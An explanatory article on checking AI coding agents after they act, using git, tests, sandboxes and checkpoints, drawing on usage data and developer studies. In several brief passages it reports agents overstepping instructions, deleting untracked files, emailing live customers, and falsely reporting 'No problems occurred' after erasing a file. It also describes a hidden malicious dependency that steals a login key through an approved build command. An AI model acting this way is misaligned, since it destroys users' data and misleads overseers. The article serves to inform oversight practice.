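# After-the-fact checking of AI agents through version control, tests and rollback

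## Approving each step or checking the result afterwards

After-the-fact checking is a way of supervising AI agents in which the user lets the agent work without approving each action, then inspects the result, tests it and undoes what went wrong. An AI agent here is a large language model that can act through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or calling an online service. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are currently the main kind of agent that works directly on a user's own computer. After-the-fact checking suits software projects especially well because programmers kept a history of their code and wrote automatic tests long before they used agents.

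Instead of checking the result afterwards, a user can approve each action before the agent takes it. This can prevent harm, but the user has to judge the action before seeing its effects. Checking afterwards lets the user see the effects, though some may be impossible to undo by then.

### The agent loop and the approval prompt

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program that turns some of that text into operations on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents damage users' files, calls this program the harness and the model's structured requests tool calls. When the user types a task, the harness sends it to the model along with a description of the available tools, and the model responds with a tool call. The harness runs the call and passes the output back to the model, which responds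 with the next call. The cycle ends when the model returns text with no tool call.

Anthropic's *Agent loop* illustrates these steps with a small example. A user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads the file and its tests. In the third it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth it writes a closing message. A larger task can take dozens of tool calls, and Zhong and colleagues note that a session may run to hundreds of cycles.

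An approval prompt is the agent's request for permission before it runs a command, edits a file or calls a service. The harness holds the tool call, shows it to the user and waits. If the user refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits and commands, so the small repair above would stop about three times, once for each test run and once for the edit. A long task would stop many more times. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which announced a way around these stops in March 2026, explains that under the earlier default a user could not start a large task and walk away.

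Auto-approve is any setting that lets an agent act without approval prompts. These settings differ in what replaces the prompt. In Claude Code's accept-edits mode, the agent edits project files without prior review, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends this mode to users who prefer to review changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in this mode. A third setting, which Anthropic advises against using outside isolated environments, removes nearly all checks. By Anthropic's count, users accepted 93% of prompts, so many had already stopped exercising much choice.

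OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two controls in Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for permission. On launch, Codex checks whether the project folder is under version control. If it is, the user has a record to recover from, and Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there without asking. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access.

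Prompts can also fail when the user is neither tired nor rushed. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious component hidden among its dependencies. The agent asks to run an ordinary build command, and the prompt shows only that command. Once the user approves it, the build reads the user's private login key and alters the settings of the command line. Reviewing the finished code can miss harm too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the code that the agent hands over.

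### Version control, tests and sandboxes

Git is the version-control program that most software projects use. A commit is a saved state of the project's tracked files, and the working files are the files in the project folder as they stand now. If a developer commits `prices.txt` with a price of 10 and an agent then changes the price to 12, the developer can restore the committed version. A diff is a line-by-line list of what changed between two saved states, or between a saved state and the working files. In this example, it would show the line with the 10 removed and a line with the 12 added.

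According to Git's manual, a revert is a new commit that reverses an earlier one. The price goes back to 10, and the history keeps both the change and its reversal. The command requires that the working files have no uncommitted changes. The developer can also "push" commits to a remote copy of the history on a server such as GitHub. If the agent deletes the whole project folder, everything the developer has pushed is still on the server.

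All of this applies only to tracked files. According to *Recording Changes to the Repository*, a chapter of the handbook on git's website, a new file stays out of every commit until the user explicitly adds it. Developers can also list patterns of files for git to ignore, typically logs and build output, and git then leaves those files out of its reports. The chapter warns that git cannot recover data that was never committed.

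A test suite is a set of programs that run the code and check that it behaves as expected. One test might put two items priced at 10 in a shopping basket and check that the total is 20. In continuous integration, a server runs the test suite whenever someone pushes commits, so a developer who forgot to run the tests still learns of a failure within minutes.

A sandbox limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. For example, it might let an agent delete anything in the project folder but nothing in the user's photo library. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a setup in which the user chooses the permitted files and network addresses beforehand, and the operating system enforces those limits on every command and every process that the command starts. A sandbox reduces the area that a later check has to search for mistakes, but it does not find or undo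 them.

A checkpoint is a snapshot that the agent product takes during a session. Claude Code takes one before each user message, and the user can pick an earlier message from a menu to return the code to that point. Anthropic presents this as quick recovery within a session, not as a substitute for git, because checkpoints leave out some changes, including those made by shell commands. Rollback is the general term for returning files or data to an earlier saved state, by any of these means or others. For example, a company might restore last night's copy of its customer database after a faulty import.

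### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a rollback can restore everything it changed to its earlier state. It is compensable if a rollback can't do this but a new action can offset the effects without erasing them, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. It is irreversible if neither rollback nor compensation is possible with acceptable expense and effort.

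The same command can fall into any of these classes, depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if a commit contains its latest version, but irreversible if the file was never committed and no backup exists. Reversibility also depends on what the action affects. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that checkpoints can undo file edits but not actions on databases, online services or live deployments. Leaked passwords and keys can be only partly compensated for. The owner can stop further use by cancelling a key and issuing a new one, but "a leaked credential cannot be unread", as Zhong and colleagues put it, and an attacker keeps anything copied before the key was cancelled.

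### Four conditions for a late repair

A late check repairs an error only if all four of the following hold.

1. The prior state was recorded. Somewhere there is a commit, a checkpoint or a backup from before the error that contains the thing the agent damaged. OpenAI advises users to start from a state with no uncommitted changes before they delegate work to Codex, and to commit often.

2. Some signal exposes the error. This may be a failing test, a suspicious line in a diff, or a complaint from a customer. The agent's own closing report is a poor signal. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

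3. Someone acts on the signal in time. The deadline is the point at which the damage spreads or the record disappears: the faulty code goes live, say, or a backup expires. Claude Code, for instance, deletes a session's file snapshots after about 30 days by default. The one who acts need not be a person. When a test fails inside the agent loop, the output goes back to the model, which may correct its own edit seconds later.

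4. The state can be restored without destroying later work. Returning a whole project to yesterday's commit removes yesterday's mistake along with everything good that has happened since. A targeted revert avoids this, provided that the mistake sits in a commit of its own and later commits have not changed the same lines.

An error is repaired only if all four conditions hold, so moderate weaknesses compound quickly. If 90% of errors meet the first condition, and each later condition holds for 90% of the errors that met the earlier ones, about 66% of errors are repaired (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Raising the second figure to 0.99 with a much better test suite would bring the total only to about 72%. These figures are illustrative, and in practice failures tend to cluster. For example, if an agent deletes a file that git does not track, the deletion does not appear in a diff and git has no saved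 copy to restore.

### An invented example: the payment library

In an invented example, a developer who runs a small online shop asks an agent to upgrade the software library that handles payments. She commits her tracked files, turns on auto-approve and goes to lunch. The agent takes 40 actions, including reading code, installing the new version, editing eleven files and running the tests. It then reports that the upgrade is complete and all tests pass. Thirty-seven of the actions are sound, and three are not.

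At action 12 the agent edits `refunds.py`, a tracked file. The old library expected amounts in euros and the new one expects cents, but the rewritten line still passes euros, so a refund of €20 will pay out 20 cents. At action 23, while tidying the folder, it runs a shell command that deletes `disputes.csv`. The developer had kept notes there by hand for months on how she settled disputed payments, and she never added the file to git. At action 31 it runs the shop's mailing script to try out the new receipts. The script uses the live customer list and emails 1,900 people a notice that their payment has failed.

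| Condition | Wrong edit to `refunds.py` | Deletion of `disputes.csv` | Email to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state recorded | Yes, in the commit before lunch | No, unless a separate backup exists | No saved state of a customer's inbox exists |
| A signal exposes it | Only if a test covers refund amounts or she spots the line in the diff | Not until she looks for the file | Yes, within minutes, as customers reply |
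| Someone acts in time | Yes, if before the code goes live | Only if a backup exists and has not expired | She reacts at once, but after delivery |
| Restoring spares later work | Yes, with a correction to one line | Yes, a restored file disturbs nothing | Nothing can be restored |

Late checking suits mistakes like the wrong edit best, but even here the outcome depends on the second and third conditions. The tests passed because none of them checks the amount of a refund. The diff contains the faulty line, but it looks correct to a reader who does not know that the new library counts in cents. If she catches the error that afternoon, she should correct only that line rather than return `refunds.py` to the noon version, because the file also contains changes that the new library needs. If she misses it and publishes the code, customers receive refunds that are too small for weeks, until one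 of them complains. Correcting the line still repairs the program, but she also has to pay each customer the difference, so the error is no longer reversible, only compensable.

The deletion fails the first condition because git has no copy of the file. A Claude Code checkpoint would not have one either, because the agent used a shell command. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have allowed the deletion, since the file was inside it. Anthropic intends accept-edits mode for people who review with a diff afterwards, but the mode lets the agent delete files in the project folder without a prompt, and a diff does not list the loss of an untracked file. Auto mode offers some protection because its classifier by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, though Anthropic does not claim that the mode guarantees safety. An approval prompt naming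 `disputes.csv` would probably have saved the file if she had read the prompt. Committing the file to git before lunch would have made the deletion as easy to undo as any other.

The email reverses the pattern because the developer learns of this error first but can do the least about it. An apology email can make up for the confusion, but it does not help a customer who has already paid twice, or who has cancelled an order and bought elsewhere. Only a control that operates before the script runs could have prevented this. Under Codex's default settings, for example, commands need the user's approval to access the network, so the script would have stopped at a prompt before sending any email.

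## How many users skip approval, and what they check instead

Anthropic has the most complete counts of how often people let an agent run without approving its actions, because it can observe whole Claude Code sessions. Researchers have had to ask developers or watch them work to find out what they check after skipping approval.

### Auto-approve in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as steadily growing trust.

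Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so part of the rise may instead come from users who changed a setting they had never liked. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, so the upper end of the curve describes unusually heavy users. Cautious people may also have stopped using the product sooner, which would raise the share even if nobody changed their habits. The figures predate auto mode, and the share of sessions that run with few or no prompts is probably higher now.

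Users who auto-approve an agent's actions can still interrupt it while it works. Anthropic measured the share of turns that users interrupted, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

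Even a user who interrupts 9% of turns leaves most of the agent's work uninterrupted. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, a typical session has about four turns, and each user message sets off about ten actions. At that length, such a user stops the agent roughly once in three sessions.

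Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, for example by testing or committing the work. Because the first category combines corrections with missing context, these figures don't show how many interruptions caught a mistake. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

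Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts, but gives no sample or period for the figure. Anthropic mentions it alongside "approval fatigue", its term for users who keep clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention. The rate alone doesn't show inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would accept 95% of proposed actions if 95% were sound. The more important figure is how many harmful actions users let through, which Anthropic does not give. Users do refuse some harmful actions. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the problem had come to light afterwards.

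In the same post, Anthropic says auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier because the user can review those edits through version control. The design therefore depends on someone looking at the diff.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls that its customers' agents had made through its API, where about half of the activity is software work. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic warns that Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 40 actions per session would take an irreversible one about every third session. Coding sessions may well contain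 fewer, since the figure also covers agents that write to customers.

### A survey of 203 developers

Usage records cover only what happened inside the product, so they don't show whether the user later read the diff in another program or asked a colleague to look at the change. Wu and colleagues asked developers about both kinds of check over five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and offered US$6 for a valid response.

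Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 122 under fixed rules, including 43 duplicates, 27 failed attention checks and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The largest cut was of 251 responses from the LinkedIn group that had taken less than 13 minutes, which the researchers dropped because completion times in that group fell into two clusters. They also inspected 38 suspicious cases by hand and excluded seven, one of which contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". They acknowledge that the screening may have removed some honest answers. If people who hurry through surveys also hurry through approval prompts, the remaining sample somewhat overrepresents careful users.

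Half of the respondents used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States. Thirty-eight percent worked on production systems, and 32% worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 130 (64%) often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%). The table groups the checks respondents reported by whether the check comes before or after the agent's work.

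| Check | When | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | Before | 63% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | Before | 53% |
| Compare the output with the requirements | After | 63% |
| Inspect diffs | After | 56% |
| Work out the approach behind the changes | After | 53% |
| Require additional human review of high-risk changes | After | 50% |
| Rely on automated tests or continuous integration | After | 38% |
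| Have another developer review the code | After | 21% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | After | 20% |
| Have another AI tool review the code | After | 12% |

Most of the common later checks concern the code. Only one respondent in five kept or examined a record of the agent's actions, which may be the only trace of an untracked file it deleted or an email it sent. Auto mode lets edits through because a user can review them later, but 44% of these developers did not report inspecting diffs, though some of them may read the changed files directly.

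Of the 202 respondents who review code and answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code agents produce. More than half had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across many files, and half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

The survey also asked, in an open question, what would make respondents willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work and 19% for reversibility, which included rollback, checkpoints, sandboxes and other ways to limit or undo damage. One respondent wanted a guarantee that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". The 19% is hard to interpret, because developers who already rely on git may not think to ask for something they have.

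### Do later checks replace approval?

Developers often defend auto-approve by saying that they now focus on the result instead of the approval prompt. Some evidence fits this. Both auto-approve and interruptions increase with experience, and 57% of respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. More than half inspect diffs, so later checks are common.

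Later checks replace approval, though, only if the same people approve less and check more. Anthropic's two curves can't show this, because they plot auto-approve and interruptions separately against the number of sessions, and the sessions on auto-approve may not be the ones with more interruptions. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would call for more human input under any approval setting.

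If careful review of the finished code replaces close checking of each action, survey respondents who review the code carefully should approve actions more loosely than others do. Wu and colleagues found no such association. Among the 105 who said they read most or all of the agents' code with care, 61% often let at least one kind of action pass without a close look, compared with 67% of the other 97. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the replacement claim and could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, which allows for a moderate association in either direction.

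The respondents who inspected diffs fit the claim even less well. They looked more closely than others before approving actions that read secrets, accessed personal or proprietary data, changed production settings or ran destructive commands. Perhaps people who review diffs carefully are also careful when approving actions. Or they may have noticed which harms a diff cannot reveal, and save their attention at the approval prompt for those.

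Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who give agents more freedom compensate with more safeguards. Respondents rated how independently they let the agent work on each of 11 activities, such as planning or testing. The researchers compared these ratings with the use of each safeguard and found no statistically significant association in any of the 110 pairs of activity and safeguard. But more freedom was associated with looser approval in 48 of 77 pairs of activity and action type. Some safeguards, such as restricted access, operate before the agent acts, so the 110 comparisons do not test later checks alone.

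Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved more loosely than others for six of the seven action types. An agent's autonomy seems to depend far more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the autonomy ratings, and differences between activities explained about 2%.

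These results weaken the replacement claim but don't refute it, because the survey recorded each person only once and replacement is a change over time. Suppose that in January Ana reads every prompt and skims the diffs, and that by June she approves everything and reads every diff. Ben approves everything and reads nothing all year. A survey in June would find no association between loose approval and careful code review, because both people approve everything and only Ana reviews the code. It would miss that Ana had replaced one check with the other.

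The answers are also self-reports, and people tend to overstate how carefully they work. Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents approve without close review, which differs from running on auto-approve, where few or no prompts appear. They did not ask about lists of pre-approved commands. Lax approval is not always a mistake, since a developer may have good reason to approve a familiar, low-risk command without close review.

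### How professionals describe the practice

Observation and interview studies of developers have small samples, but they show how the checks fit together. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience for 45 minutes each as they worked with agents on tasks of their own choosing. They also surveyed 99 experienced developers found through AI-related projects on GitHub.

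Nine of the 13 users worked on tasks within their expertise and reviewed every change the agent made. Some read diffs in their editor or in git, and several also ran the program from the command line or tried its interface. They then told the agent what to fix or corrected the code by hand. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and judged the result by running the program, and two of them refused additional software the agent tried to install. The thirteenth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the codebase.

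Few of these developers let the agent run for long before checking. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time, and the median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. Checking after each small step differs greatly from checking after a long unattended run, because the developer still remembers what she asked for and a mistake has little later work on top of it.

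The full routine of committing first, letting the agent run and then reading the diff or running the tests appears less often in these accounts than its popularity would suggest. Only four participants, two in the observations and two in the survey, mentioned version control as a way to make rollback easier. That probably understates its use, because experienced programmers commit out of habit and may not mention it. Still, four mentions are weak evidence that developers plan for rollback before they delegate.

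Huang and colleagues found close control in late 2025, while Wu and colleagues found loose approval a year later. Agents changed between the studies, and both relied on volunteers, but the findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues mostly describe control over design and code, and Wu and colleagues' respondents were also more careful with code than with actions.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Nearly all used agents at least several times a week. The researchers identified four forms of oversight: configuring the agent before the first prompt, planning the work with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Some of the work that made reviewing manageable took place before the agent started.

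Developers also struggled to review agent-written code, and as a shortcut, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users in well-resourced organisations, and expect less experienced people to struggle more with the same difficulties.

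### Users without programming training

People who have never programmed can now produce working software by describing what they want. "Vibe coding" is the common name for generating software through prompts, judging it mainly by running it, and asking the AI to try again when it fails. Professionals do it too. *Vibe coding* (2025), an early study of such sessions, describes a cycle of prompting, quick evaluation, debugging and refinement. People in those sessions still needed programming knowledge to evaluate code quickly and to decide when to take over by hand.

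Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, compared 54 people without programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals, all of whom vibe coded. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and only the untrained group included people who never do. However, all three groups agreed that the code can look correct and then misbehave, and they did not differ significantly in how often they ran code unchecked or trusted code they did not understand.

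Larger differences appeared once something went wrong. Untrained users were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that awareness of the risks is widespread, but the ability to act on it depends on experience. In terms of the four conditions for a late repair, these users may see the signal but be unable to act on it in time. If the fault is not visible in the running program, they probably miss the signal too. In the payment example, someone without training could click through the upgraded shop and see a refund go through without noticing that it paid 20 cents.

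Practice mattered more than being a professional. When the researchers accounted for how long and how much people had used AI tools, and how many hours a week they coded without them, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. People who coded more on their own checked AI-generated code more often and relied less on repeated prompting. Nearly half of the untrained group never coded without AI, so they had little chance to build that skill. The sample is less informative about agents, because three-quarters of the respondents used ChatGPT and only a minority used Claude, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Many probably copied code out of a chat window. The researchers could also match 96 people to their earlier screening answers, and a quarter of them had classed themselves differently four weeks before.

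People's published accounts of their own work suggest even less checking. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forums and technical reports, covers 132 instances of checking practice. People skipped checks altogether in 36% of them, tested or edited by hand in 29%, trusted the code without scrutiny in 18%, and left the checking to the AI in 10%. These figures reflect only what people chose to write about, and a post about shipping untested code may attract more readers than one about careful testing.

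Anthropic's later study found a smaller gap in how sessions end. Claude inferred users' occupations and judged whether each session had succeeded. A "verified" success also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success in 34% and everyone else in 29%. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the rest. Anthropic cannot observe what happened to the code after the session, so a session whose tests passed counts as a verified success even if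 the program later failed.

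## What git and built-in checkpoints can restore

Git and the checkpoints built into agent products save copies of files that can be restored if someone finds an agent's mistake later. Git saves a copy when a person or an agent runs the right commands. Agent products save copies automatically, but only of certain files and at certain moments.

### What git saves, and when

Git has no copy of a new file such as `prices.txt` until someone runs `git add`, which copies the file into the index. The index holds what the next commit will contain, and `git commit` saves it as a commit. Git's handbook calls the index the staging area, but this is different from staging an agent's changes, which means holding them apart from the real files until the user accepts them.

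A commit holds each file as it was at the last `git add`, which may not be the latest version. If an agent runs `git add` on `prices.txt` when the price is 12, then changes the price to 15 and commits, the commit contains the 12, according to Git's handbook, and the 15 exists only in the working file. The shortcut `git commit -a` avoids this by first adding every changed file that git already tracks, but it skips new files, so a file the agent has just created is left without a saved copy.

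The index also affects what a reviewer sees. On its own, `git diff` compares the working files with the index, so it shows nothing once the agent has added all its edits to the index, and a developer may conclude that nothing has changed. `git diff --staged` shows the added edits. If the agent has already committed them, the developer has to compare the latest commit with the last one from before the agent started.

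Besides commits, git keeps the reflog, a local log of the commits the project has been on. Every commit, branch switch or reset adds an entry. In an example from Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, resetting a five-commit project to its third commit removes the last two from the project's history, but their data remains in git's database. The reflog lists the fifth commit's identifier, and creating a new branch at that commit brings both back. If the reflog is also missing, `git fsck --full` searches the database for commits that nothing refers to.

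These copies are temporary. According to Git's manual, reflog entries expire by default after 90 days, or after 30 days for commits that are no longer part of the current branch, such as those a reset has discarded. Git's routine cleanup can later delete the commits themselves. The reflog also stays on one computer, so if an agent works on a temporary cloud machine, its reflog disappears with the machine.

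A clone, meaning a full copy of the project from the server, includes every version of every file in the project's history, so each colleague's clone is a backup of what was on the server when they last downloaded from it. This also makes some mistakes very hard to erase. In the handbook's example, someone commits a 5 MB archive by accident and removes it in the next commit, yet everyone who clones the project still downloads it. A password that an agent commits and pushes stays in the history in the same way, even after a revert. Erasing it means rewriting that commit and every later one and asking all contributors to move their work onto the new versions, and older clones will still contain the password.

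### Commands that destroy unsaved or shared work

Some ordinary git commands delete work that git has no copy of. An agent may run them for a sensible reason, such as clearing away a failed attempt.

`git reset --hard` moves the project to a chosen commit and makes the tracked files match it. The user can use the reflog to recover any commits this drops from the branch, and Git also stores the branch's previous position as `ORIG_HEAD`. But uncommitted edits to tracked files are lost unless someone had added them to the index. adamj.eu's *Git* (2024), a programmer's blog post about the command, recommends `git reset --keep` instead, which stops if it would overwrite uncommitted edits.

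Untracked files usually survive a hard reset, but Git's manual warns that the command deletes any that are in the way of a tracked file it has to write. It also deletes a new file that someone has added to the index but never committed, as a user describes in *Git reset --hard with staged changes* on the Git mailing list. The online tutorial *git reset --hard Explained*, from phoenixNAP, wrongly says that such a file merely becomes untracked. The deleted file's contents are often still recoverable, because `git add` copied them into Git's database. `git fsck` can find them there, though without the file's name.

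`git clean` deletes untracked files, and with the option `-x` it also deletes ignored files, which often include passwords and local settings. Git cannot restore any of these files afterwards. According to Git's manual, the command by default does nothing unless the user adds `-f` to force it or `-n` to preview it. This protects a careless person, but an agent can easily add `-f`. In the payment example, `git clean -f` would have deleted `disputes.csv` just as the shell command did.

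A forced push replaces a branch on the server with the version on the agent's computer, even if the server has commits that this computer lacks. An ordinary push fails in that situation. If a colleague pushes three commits in the morning and the agent force-pushes from yesterday's copy in the afternoon, the three commits drop out of the shared branch. The agent's computer never had them, so its reflog can't restore them. The colleague can push them again from her own computer, but anyone who has downloaded the replaced branch then has to reconcile two histories. Using `--force-with-lease` reduces the risk by rejecting the push if the server's branch has changed since the agent's computer last downloaded it.

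Recovery also depends on the discarded objects still being in git's database. `git prune --expire now` immediately deletes every object that nothing refers to. The handbook uses it, after deleting the reflog, to remove the unwanted archive completely. An agent asked to shrink a project might follow the same steps, which would also delete any commits that an earlier reset had discarded.

### Two checkpoint designs

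Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains how checkpoints work in agents that developers build on the software behind Claude Code. The software backs up a file before one of the agent's editing tools changes it. Rewinding restores the changed files from these backups and deletes files that the editing tools created. The backups don't depend on git, so rewinding also restores untracked files that an editing tool overwrote.

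Rewinding does not undo changes made by shell commands. It also does not undo creating, moving or deleting a directory, and it does not cover files on remote or network drives. According to Anthropic's documentation, it usually does not undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of a task. It also skips linked files, which some package managers routinely create, and shows a warning with the number skipped. Checkpoints belong to one session, though a user can reopen the session and rewind later. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints.

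According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, commits the project's files to a second, hidden git repository after each tool use, including shell commands. These snapshots include files that the project's own git does not track, according to the documentation, which lists no exceptions. A user with an important ignored file should still test whether Cline restores it, because programs that copy whole folders often skip some kinds of file.

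How often a tool saves checkpoints matters in a long run. In the payment example, the developer sends one message and the agent takes 40 actions, so Claude Code has a single restore point, from before lunch. Rewinding to it removes the faulty line in `refunds.py` and every good edit. Cline would have a snapshot from after action 22, one step before the agent deleted `disputes.csv`. The developer could restore that snapshot, copy her notes somewhere else, restore the latest snapshot and put the notes back.

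Cline's documentation suggests considering turning snapshots off in very large projects, where they can take up a lot of storage and slow the agent down. Neither product undoes the agent's changes to the project's own git history, so if the agent has committed a faulty change, restoring the files leaves that commit in place.

### Seven actions compared

The table applies when the developer committed the tracked files before the agent started and a Cline snapshot exists from before each action. A database migration is a change to a database's structure, such as removing a column.

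| Agent's action | Git | Claude Code checkpoints | Cline checkpoints | What none of them restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a tracked file with an editing tool | Yes, to the last commit | Yes, to an earlier user message | Yes, to an earlier tool use | Nothing is missing |
| Deletes a tracked file with a shell command | Yes, to the last commit | No | Yes | Nothing is missing |
| Overwrites an untracked file | No | Only if an editing tool did it | Yes | Nothing is missing |
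| Changes an ignored file of passwords | No | Only if an editing tool did it | Yes, if snapshots include ignored files | Secrecy, if the agent exposed a password |
| Moves a directory | Tracked files, to their old place | No | Files, to their old place | Nothing inside the project |
| Runs a database migration | The migration script, not the data | No | No, unless the database is a file in the project | Data on a database server |
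| Pushes to a remote | A revert corrects the latest version | No | No | Copies that others have downloaded |

Moving a directory is less serious than the table may suggest, because anyone who notices the move can move it back by hand. The migration is more serious because reverting the script restores the code but not the values in a deleted column, which can be recovered only from a separate database backup.

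Cline's documentation claims that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is roughly right for the first five actions, provided that the snapshots are complete and the user notices the mistake soon. The claim appears on a page about undoing code changes, where it is most plausible. But the page also recommends auto-approving both commands and file edits, then reviewing the final result. Agents use commands to reach databases, remote servers and mailing scripts, so the recommended setting allows mistakes that checkpoints cannot undo.

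Restoring a snapshot also discards more work the longer a fault goes unnoticed. If the developer discovers the faulty refund line after three weeks, restoring the old snapshot would undo three weeks of other work, so she can use it only as a record of what the file used to contain.

### Undoing an error after later work

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) proposed five classes of reversibility for agent actions and tested, among other things, what happens when someone changes a file between the agent's error and the undo. For the file experiment, they used four versions of a small text file that differed only in character set and line endings. After a simulated agent edit, a later writer changed nothing, a separate paragraph or the same line. In a further scenario, saving a copy beforehand was impossible.

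The experiment compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The first restored the whole old file. The second did so only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. It removes the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's, unless the two overlap. Testing each method on four file versions in four scenarios gave 48 observations.

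In the 12 cases with a saved copy, putting back the whole file always restored the original text, but in eight of them it also erased the later writer's work. The cautious method lost nothing but completed the repair only in the four cases without a later edit. The merge completed the repair in eight cases and left the four with overlapping edits for a person to resolve. The other 12 cases had no saved copy, and the system withheld the agent's edit.

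Git's revert command uses a three-way merge, so it can undo a change while keeping later work. Checkpoints, as Anthropic and Cline describe them, work more like restoring the whole old file. If a developer corrects a file by hand after an agent edits it, then rewinds to before the agent's edit, she will probably lose her correction too.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools that let agents operate git and SQLite, a small database program that keeps its data in one file. They tried 16 situations with two text variants each, for 32 observations, and a complete repeat gave the same results. Undoing an ordinary commit worked with the documented method, a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files alone.

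The soft reset did not fully undo a commit that completed a merge. The branch, the index and the files returned to their earlier state, but the reset did not restore git's markers of a merge in progress. If a developer then commits again without noticing, git records an ordinary commit, and the history does not show the merge.

The undo failed worse when a colleague had committed on top of the agent's commit. Going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. When the researchers checked beforehand whether the latest commit was still the agent's, the undo stopped and the colleague's commit stayed on the branch.

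The database behaved similarly. Deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also erased a row someone had since added to that table. SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command could not reverse an update because the tool had already made the change permanent before it returned. Waghmare and Sufi could reverse the update only by saving the old value beforehand. They wrote it back only if nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

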